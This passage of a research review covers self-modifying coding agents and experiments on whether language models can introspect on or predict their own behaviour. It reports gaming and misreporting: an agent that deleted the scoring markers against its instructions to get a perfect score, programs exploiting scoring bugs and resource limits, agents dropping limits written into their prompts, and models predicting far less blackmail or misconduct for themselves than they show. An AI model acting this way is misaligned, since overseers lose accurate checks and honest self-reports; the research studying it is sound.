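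In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) used the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs to test whether the diagnosis of a failed task guides the edit that follows. The system usually picks the task at random from those the parent agent failed. If the diagnosis guides the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of task made no difference. A typical edit on SWE-bench repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

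Selection could have produced the rising score from edits like these. Rong He simulated runs in which some edits helped and others did harm, with an average effect of zero, and the system favoured the best results. The top score in these simulations was typically 51 percent, almost exactly what the real system achieved. The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the instructions to o1 asked for general improvements, and an edit that helped with every task equally wouldn't favour the chosen task. Early in the run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

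The one clear effect of self-editing was that more edits left a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49 percent did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 percent when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 percent. The original agent got worse at editing its descendants as their code changed, while the descendants could still edit themselves. But Rong He found no sign that better agents made better edits, which would have to happen for improvement to speed itself up.

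The hyperagents provide better evidence of this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the editing part of hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, and had it build agents to grade mathematical proofs. After 50 rounds, the best agents it built typically scored 62 percent, while those built by the original editing part still scored zero. But the advantage may be mostly a head start. When the editing part could keep changing, agents descended from the experienced hyperagents reached 64 percent after 200 rounds and those that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

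### Higher scores without better work

A system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that exploit mistakes in the scoring. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in which Claude made up the results of commands it had never run. The scoring code detected this by looking for special markers. After two edits, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without fixing the fault. Such cases were more common when the agents could read the scoring code.

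Zelikman and colleagues found similar problems. One program returned its answers in an unexpected layout, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. The improver also selected programs that exceeded their resource limits, because they did better than programs that stayed within them.

None of this requires an agent whose goal is a high score. EURISKO's rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries arose in much the same way. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe keeps its goal because it judges every change by its present utility function. In self-editing language-model agents, changes are instead kept or discarded based on an external benchmark, and any goals written into the agent are text that can be edited too. When Zelikman and colleagues put the resource limits in the improver's own prompt, later versions often dropped them for "simplification",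 so the researchers moved the limits into the task description.

To test the effect of written values, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values, which the system restored before every session. Across six tasks, agents whose statement favoured bold changes wrote better programs than agents with no stated values, and agents with the opposite values wrote worse ones. When the agents could revise their values, the gap between these two groups narrowed from both sides, which suggests that they did not keep the values they started with. The values were closer to working habits than to final goals, so this is only indirect evidence about whether an agent would protect a goal it cared about. In the main experiment, the values were stable because the agents couldn't change them,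 as with Lenat's protected layer in EURISKO.

### Agents that rewrite their memory and instructions

An agent can also modify itself without touching any code. Some personal agents run continuously, save memories and edit a file describing their own character, which they load in every later session. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides such an agent into five layers that change at different speeds:

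- **Pretraining**, which gives the model its general abilities, is effectively fixed once the agent is in use.
- **Later training**, which shapes its usual behaviour, also changes very little.
- **The self-description** can change in an instant, but a person can read it and change it back.
- **Memory** builds up over many sessions. A person can read it too, without being able to tell how strongly each entry will affect behaviour.
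- **Updates to the weights** during use, if the system allows them, are less frequent and the hardest to inspect.

Tallam tested what happens when a person reverses a change to only one layer. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive ones. An agent using the edited version dealt with a series of users and decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. A second model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4. The share of the change that survived was therefore

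(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used only five questions and had no comparison with an agent that kept its original description throughout. The users rewarded speed and confidence, so the memories might have made such an agent more decisive too. Still, the result shows why undoing one change may not restore an agent's old behaviour, and how a self-description can become false. The restored file described a careful agent, but the agent loading it was no longer very careful. The rating for how well its behaviour matched its own description fell from 7.0 to 3.6 after the restoration.

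### Laboratories whose models write the code

The coding agents above do not change the model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a small effect on how the company trains its models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts as a language model that varies the better programs found so far and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores them. AlphaEvolve applies the same loop to a user's program instead of its own code, so it is more like a superoptimiser than like the Darwin Gödel Machine. People also do much of the work of deciding what to optimise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining the goals they gave it.

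According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up an important routine in the training of Gemini, the model inside AlphaEvolve, by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The announcement includes no control run to measure whether this made AlphaEvolve better. Faster training alone produces much the same model sooner, just as a recompiled compiler runs faster without becoming better at optimising. The laboratory would have to use the saved time to improve the model.

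That means the whole laboratory might count as a self-modifying system. It does if the system includes the people, but so did every AI laboratory before language models existed. A system made up of only the models and the software around them would count only if they put changes into effect themselves, as the script that recompiles a compiler every night does.

AlphaEvolve finds better programs for Google to use, but it doesn't edit its own code. One of these programs, a rule for scheduling work in data centres, frees an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing worldwide. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly. Both could help Google train better models, but only if people decide to use the savings that way.

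The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't improve its underlying language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they leave this for future work because training takes a lot of computation and would make the system much more complicated.

This evidence from 2025 suggests that a laboratory like Google DeepMind modifies itself only if its researchers count as part of it. As Eric Drexler has argued, AI could still speed up its own development through many separate tools and people, without any single agent improving itself.

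### How well the agents know themselves

All these coding agents can describe themselves, at least in part, by opening their own files and explaining what the code does. But the files contain only the scaffold, which any programmer could understand just as well. The model's weights determine most of the agent's behavior, and the agent can't read them to see why it makes mistakes. Reading its own code therefore gives an agent no privileged access in the sense used here.

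The improvements suggest that the agents learn little that is specific to themselves. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the best scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model's score rose from 19 to 59.5 percent, a bigger gain than the older model had made. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller GPT-5.6 model did slightly better with scaffolds that a DeepSeek model had built than with those from a larger GPT-5.6 model. These scaffolds seem to contain general knowledge about how to get good code out of a language model. Leela's plan to move a rook to h4 could likewise reflect knowledge of good chess rather than knowledge of Leela.

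Self-assessment is harder to judge. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnoses the failure, and the agent that edits its own code never sees the failure. Some hyperagents did more of this themselves, building tools to track their performance and writing notes for later versions. In one note, an agent recorded that the latest version was accepting 94 percent of papers, attributed this to an over-correction in an earlier change, and proposed stricter grounds for rejection. This is self-assessment, though of a narrow kind, because the agent used a record of its own behaviour to find a fault in one edit and guide the next, as EURISKO did when it learned not to replace AND with OR.

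Such diagnoses can also be wrong. Rong He planted a bad rule in the instructions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, telling it to write numbers as words, and then had the model revise those instructions. The model followed the rule, answered "five" where the test required "5", and failed. In 6 of 12 cases, it concluded that it had failed because it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two made the rule stricter. Larger models may well do better, but a fluent explanation of a failure isn't enough to show that an agent understands what went wrong.

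These agents can manage with so little self-knowledge because their mistakes do little harm. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits on SWE-bench failed to produce a working agent, and the system discarded them. Bad edits that left the agent working also did little damage, because the archive kept the earlier versions. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that each working agent replaced the one before, the best score on SWE-bench reached only 23 percent. Omohundro's argument that safe changes need self-understanding applies much more strongly to an agent that has only one copy of itself to edit and nobody to restore it.

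## What language models can report about their own states, training and abilities

A coding agent gets no information about its language model's weights by reading its own files. The model could have another source of information about itself, because its answers come from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. But its self-descriptions in ordinary conversation may only repeat its training text. Researchers therefore alter a model's activations, or train a preference into it without describing the preference, and then ask the model about the change. They also ask models to estimate their chances of succeeding at a task and compare the estimates with the results.

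### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
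3. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one. Add the pattern to one layer of the network while the model reads the question and answers.
4. Ask the same question without adding anything, to measure false alarms.

To succeed, the model has to report an injected thought and then name the concept. If it started writing about the concept first, it could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could. With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. None of the nine models raised a false alarm in 100 trials. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports.

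Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other Claude models, all from 2025 or earlier, more capable ones were not reliably better. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
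|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings. The rates for Qwen and Llama each come from the layer with the highest rate, and they exclude incoherent answers.

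The last row shows results after removing a pattern of activation that makes Gemma refuse requests. Training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts, so a denial isn't good evidence that it detected nothing. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar effect by showing a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

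Training also creates some of the ability to detect injections. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, false alarms nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an injection as an anomaly and then guess at its content. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75 percent of the time. The models are also suggestible. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

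Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the models detect changes to their activations specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. Both models still couldn't tell injections from altered prompts when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers.

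Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection would not prove that a model represents its own states, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations became unusually large could also pass a detection test. Lindsey shares part of this concern and requires an introspective report to come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread", not just from a tendency to say "bread". The experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

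In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the anomaly and doesn't merely translate it into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which position had changed, if any. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) chose the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. They also found one group of components that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position, which is more structure than a single anomaly detector would need.

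Locating an injection may still be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to find it from the model's activations. Even when the network was untrained and had random weights, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Early in training, the classifier reached 98 percent while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The model eventually reached 90 percent. A model could therefore learn to report the obvious trace an injection leaves without being able to inspect anything else about itself.

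A model's activations can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters whether something had changed their computation. Their answers were no better than chance, although a classifier detected the changes from the activations of two of the models with 75 and 96 percent accuracy. Another model reported such changes almost perfectly after being trained to do so. Zou and colleagues had more success with models of similar size, perhaps because they selected the concepts that worked best.

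These experiments establish a limited kind of privileged access. The text is the same with and without the injection, so an outsider with only the text couldn't detect the injection. Of the three grades of reflectivity, the results support self-description, based on the model's own state rather than on descriptions of language models in its training data.

One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model can also use such information. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, and the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own, and the injection led it to the wrong answer. Omohundro's argument requires much more, because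 a machine needs to know what its parts do before it rewrites itself.

### Describing a preference that nobody named

A model's lasting habits matter more for that argument than a brief disturbance does. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without describing the habit. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could then report with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse.

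Models may need little self-knowledge to describe their trained habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with open models and three habits: taking risks, writing insecure code and steering a conversation so that the user says a certain word. After a very small change to one layer, the models described the first habit correctly in all their answers, the second in 85 percent and the third in 56 or 66 percent, depending on the word. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations worked about as well. A pattern that pushes a model towards risky options might also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, so they don't appear to draw on a general self-model.

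Plunkett and colleagues made the preferences harder to guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two products of one type, such as flats or refrigerators. Every product has five attributes, and each character has a randomly assigned weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a paper from October 2026, use the same design with open models. A product's score is

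U = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the value of an attribute, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range and pᵢ is the character's weight for it. The character chooses the product with the higher score. For example, someone buying a washing machine might give noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of +50, and so prefer quiet, expensive machines.

The design produces three sets of weights: the target weights behind the training examples, the weights that best explain the model's own choices, and the weights it reports when asked. A model could learn to choose expensive machines, as the target weights require, and still report that a high price counts against a machine, because most people would say so.

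| Model | Correlation of target and choices | Correlation of choices and report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, early in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Early in its training, Qwen chose consistently but could barely describe its preferences. Its reports became accurate later, although the training never included any reports. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report the new preferences accurately. In two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and nobody has explained why. The early gap between Qwen's choices and reports may depend on how the model answers, since it didn't appear in the one run that let Qwen reason before answering.

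Common sense can't explain the accurate reports, because the weights were random. When Plunkett and colleagues asked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini without this training to report their weights, the answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' choices. The trained models also didn't infer their preferences by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and the reports in separate conversations.

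Plunkett and colleagues could not rule out that training on the choices had separately taught the models to give the right reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each part of a small add-on to the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. The similarity between the parts used for the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The two groups' ranges overlapped, so researchers can't use the method to certify any one model.

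Atkinson and colleagues also found a possible reason why reports lag behind choices. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40. They suggest that the network has to store a preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

A shared cause connects the report to the process that produced the choices, but it doesn't show that the model represents itself. The preferences belong to characters such as Gregor Samsa, and the network may have learned that Samsa dislikes noise and used that fact in both tasks. The experiments don't demonstrate privileged access either, because an outsider can calculate the weights from the choices, as the researchers did.

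These results are evidence that models can describe themselves, and training can make their descriptions more accurate. After Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct reports for half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose from 0.54 to 0.74. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this kind of self-report unreliable without such training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge, since nothing in their training selects for an accurate self-model, but that they might acquire it.

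### Forecasting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. This is self-prediction, but a model could do it by estimating how hard each task is for models in general.

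Working on a task often made the forecasts worse. In another experiment, ten models repaired real software bugs and updated their estimates after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would eventually fail. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the rest. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a Gemini agent that had finished its work predicted a 77 percent success rate when the true rate was 22 percent. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work made their forecasts more accurate.

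Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their failures. They offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfectly predicting which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts as before and earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of them, and its profits rose.

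Sonnet's behaviour resembles self-assessment, since it had evidence of a flaw in its decisions and then decided differently. But its estimates of success fell only slightly, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. It may have become more cautious after losing money, without identifying overconfidence as the cause.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models accepted and declined contracts roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would, given their own estimates of success. Those estimates were too high, so the models earned less than they could have.

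## Language models' predictions of their choices, compared with what they choose

A forecast of success depends on how hard the task is as well as on the model. Comparing a model's predicted choice with its actual choice tests self-prediction more directly.

A model's accurate prediction of its own choice shows privileged access only if the choice can't be predicted as well without that access. Almost every AI assistant declines to help someone build a bomb, so a model trained on text about AI assistants can predict its own refusal without knowing anything specific to itself. Experiments may compare the model's prediction with that of another model shown its answers, with the average behaviour of many models, or with its own answer to a question about AI assistants in general. Much of the disagreement in this research comes from using different comparisons.

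### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the first strong evidence of privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict one feature of the answer they would give to a hypothetical prompt. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the country it would name if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would say Togo, the right answer is "o". They also asked models whether their next number would be even, or whether they would pick the option that makes more money. Asking for a feature matters because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical framing and just do the task. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

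Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On types of task left out of the training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In every pairing they report, the model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did.

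In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to change its behaviour, without giving it examples of predicting the new behaviour. Its self-predictions still moved towards the new behaviour. If the model had relied on a memorised record of its old answers, it would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then report the feature it was asked about. GPT-4o can't do that for Llama, because it doesn't have Llama's weights. If this is right, the models have privileged access only to how they are about to answer the current question. They struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

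In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without any such training, models generally did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks included naming a particular word of the model's own next reply, working out which of several paraphrased questions had led to a reply, and recovering a secret word from clues that a copy of the model had written. The secret-word task was less informative because nearly every model scored above 90 percent on it.

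In one experiment, Naphade and colleagues recorded what GPT-5.2 chose in moral dilemmas after reasoning at length. Then they made it answer without reasoning, either by choosing immediately or by forecasting what it would choose after reasoning. The forecasts came much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices did. This shows that the model can anticipate where reasoning would lead, but an outsider might be able to do so too. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast spread the network's attention more evenly over the text, which they think produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast may improve because the model analyzes the dilemma more thoroughly, without using any knowledge of itself.

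### Predicting a tendency

People who deploy a model usually care less about its next word than about its tendencies, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models know their own tendencies. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for a count of 12. The nine evaluations cover knowledge, discrimination between applicants, giving in to users, lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one, a model can pick an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. In another, it works for an airline whose customers demand things the rules forbid, and the researchers count both the violations and the calls it transfers to a human. The last evaluation gives it opportunities to blackmail, leak secrets and let someone die.

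Blandfort and Pawar asked each model 20 questions in each of many academic subjects. Whenever the model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on a different answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in and switched. The model also predicted this rate for each subject. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rates would mean that the model predicted exactly where it was most likely to give in, and 0 that its predictions did not track the actual rates at all. The table shows averages over all the models and evaluations.

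| Who makes the prediction | Whom the question is about | Information provided | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model | AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model | Itself | Its measured behaviour elsewhere | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | The same measurements | 0.28 |
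| The model | Itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model | AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, averaged | Themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so it is safest to assume the two questions work equally well. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it doesn't show that any one of them predicts the target better than the target predicts itself. A fairer comparison correlates each model's predictions with its own behaviour, which gives 0.27, and with every other model's behaviour, which gives 0.25.

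Claude Sonnet 4 may have done better with the measurements because it is good at reading data. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own records and one another's. The models had no advantage when reading their own.

A failure of self-knowledge means little if there is nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

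share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the random noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 percent. The share was only about 4 percent for knowledge, because the same subjects are hard for different models. It was about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules, but in that test the models were shown only the opening of a long conversation, so their predictions may have failed because conversations are hard to forecast.

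Discrimination is the fairest test, because about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model and each model saw everything it would later have to decide on. The correlation was 0.26 both when the models predicted themselves and when they predicted AI agents in general.

After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' average behaviour could predict, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour. This may partly reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from a good reading of the test items that the other models' average doesn't capture.

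### The flattering bias

The models predicted less misbehaviour when the question asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On the knowledge questions, where a high score is good, they rated themselves above other agents.

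Models seem to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, and a question about agents in general with an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of their answers about a typical agent. Even when shown the full scenario, models predicted almost no blackmail or lethal inaction, though the real rate in some lethal scenarios was as high as 85 percent. Their denials were stronger when the question spelled out the misconduct. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the overvalued exam answer 75 percent of the time, then predicted 0 percent once the question explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

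Models' lower predictions for themselves are sometimes more accurate than their predictions for others. Given a bare description of that exam, their predictions for themselves averaged 2 points below their real rates, while their predictions for agents in general were 31 points too high. The bias is a difference between how models describe themselves and how they describe others, and it makes "I would not" weak evidence about what a model will do.

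Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models appear to care more about a partner's payoff and about the environment when they answer questionnaires than when they make choices in strategic games.

### Larger models and extra training

Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that larger models describe themselves more accurately. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the six smaller models on four evaluations. The correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Turning on reasoning helped two of the three larger models predict their answers to the exact items, but it helped them just as much with questions about AI agents in general.

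Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it. They trained four models to predict their own answers to such questions, then tested them on unfamiliar topics. All four got better at predicting their answers, but the training also changed those answers. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with its new behaviour and 0.95 with its old behaviour, which had supplied the training examples. Gemma changed less, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well.

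A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change the behaviour again. The improvement was also narrow, carrying over to predictions about discrimination but not consistently to the other evaluations.

### Explaining a decision

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model why it made a decision, and then see whether the explanation helps an observer predict its next one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

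gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of the 30 points left to gain, or 30 percent. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains from 11 to 37 percent.

An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

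| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which is evidence of privileged access. Part of the advantage could come from the written reasoning that most of these models produce before they answer, but the Gemma models don't produce any and still had a small advantage. In the table, an outsider's explanation gave roughly 90 percent of the benefit of a model's own, so most of that benefit comes from general good sense about the case.

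Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would avoid actively intervening when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The gain from explanations was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 percent, and highest for diabetes, at 43 percent. It grew with model size among the Qwen models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones.

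### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is that Binder and colleagues asked models about one answer to one question, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many. To compare the two tasks, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its descriptions of its tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Results were similar for three other model families.

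Blandfort and Pawar suggest an untested explanation. When a model reads a question, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But no single pass through the network contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across dozens of subjects. The model could memorise such a rate, but memorising one rate wouldn't help it predict another. Researchers could test this explanation by training a classifier to find a model's rates in its activations. If the classifier succeeded, the activations would contain the rates and the model would be failing to report them.

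Training explains only some of the disagreement. The models that Binder and colleagues studied predicted themselves poorly until they were trained on thousands of examples, but Naphade and colleagues found an advantage in models without that training.

The choice of outsider also matters. Binder and colleagues compared a model with one other model at a time. An average over many models is a stronger baseline, and it predicted the target's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53 without anyone questioning the target. But a question about AI agents in general may not be a perfect control. In a preliminary test, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact knowledge questions and asked how another, named model would do. The answers fitted the answering model's own performance (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). A model that sees a question partly works it out, whomever the question is about,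 so its own ability may influence its prediction. The effect can't be large, because on the final test set a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour hardly better than that of other models.

These findings are compatible if a model can sometimes run a question through its network and report the output, but can state little about what kind of agent it is. An agent trying to find a flaw in its own decision-making, as Omohundro's argument requires, would need this more general knowledge, because a flaw usually shows up as a pattern across many decisions.

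### From stated preferences to conduct

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their decisions in detailed scenarios. A model that knew its own preferences should be able to state the ones that guide its decisions.

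Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible recipients of donations. They asked each model which recipients it preferred, then watched what it did in separate conversations:

- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the advice followed the stated preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98.
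- **Refusals.** All five models refused to give this advice more often when it concerned recipients they liked less.
- **Reading questions.** A user promised to donate prize money for correct answers. Two models were slightly more accurate when a favourite stood to gain, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no effect. For one of the two, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred.
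- **Longer tasks.** On research and hacking tasks that involved several steps, preferences made no detectable difference. This test used only ten recipients, so it could have missed a small effect.

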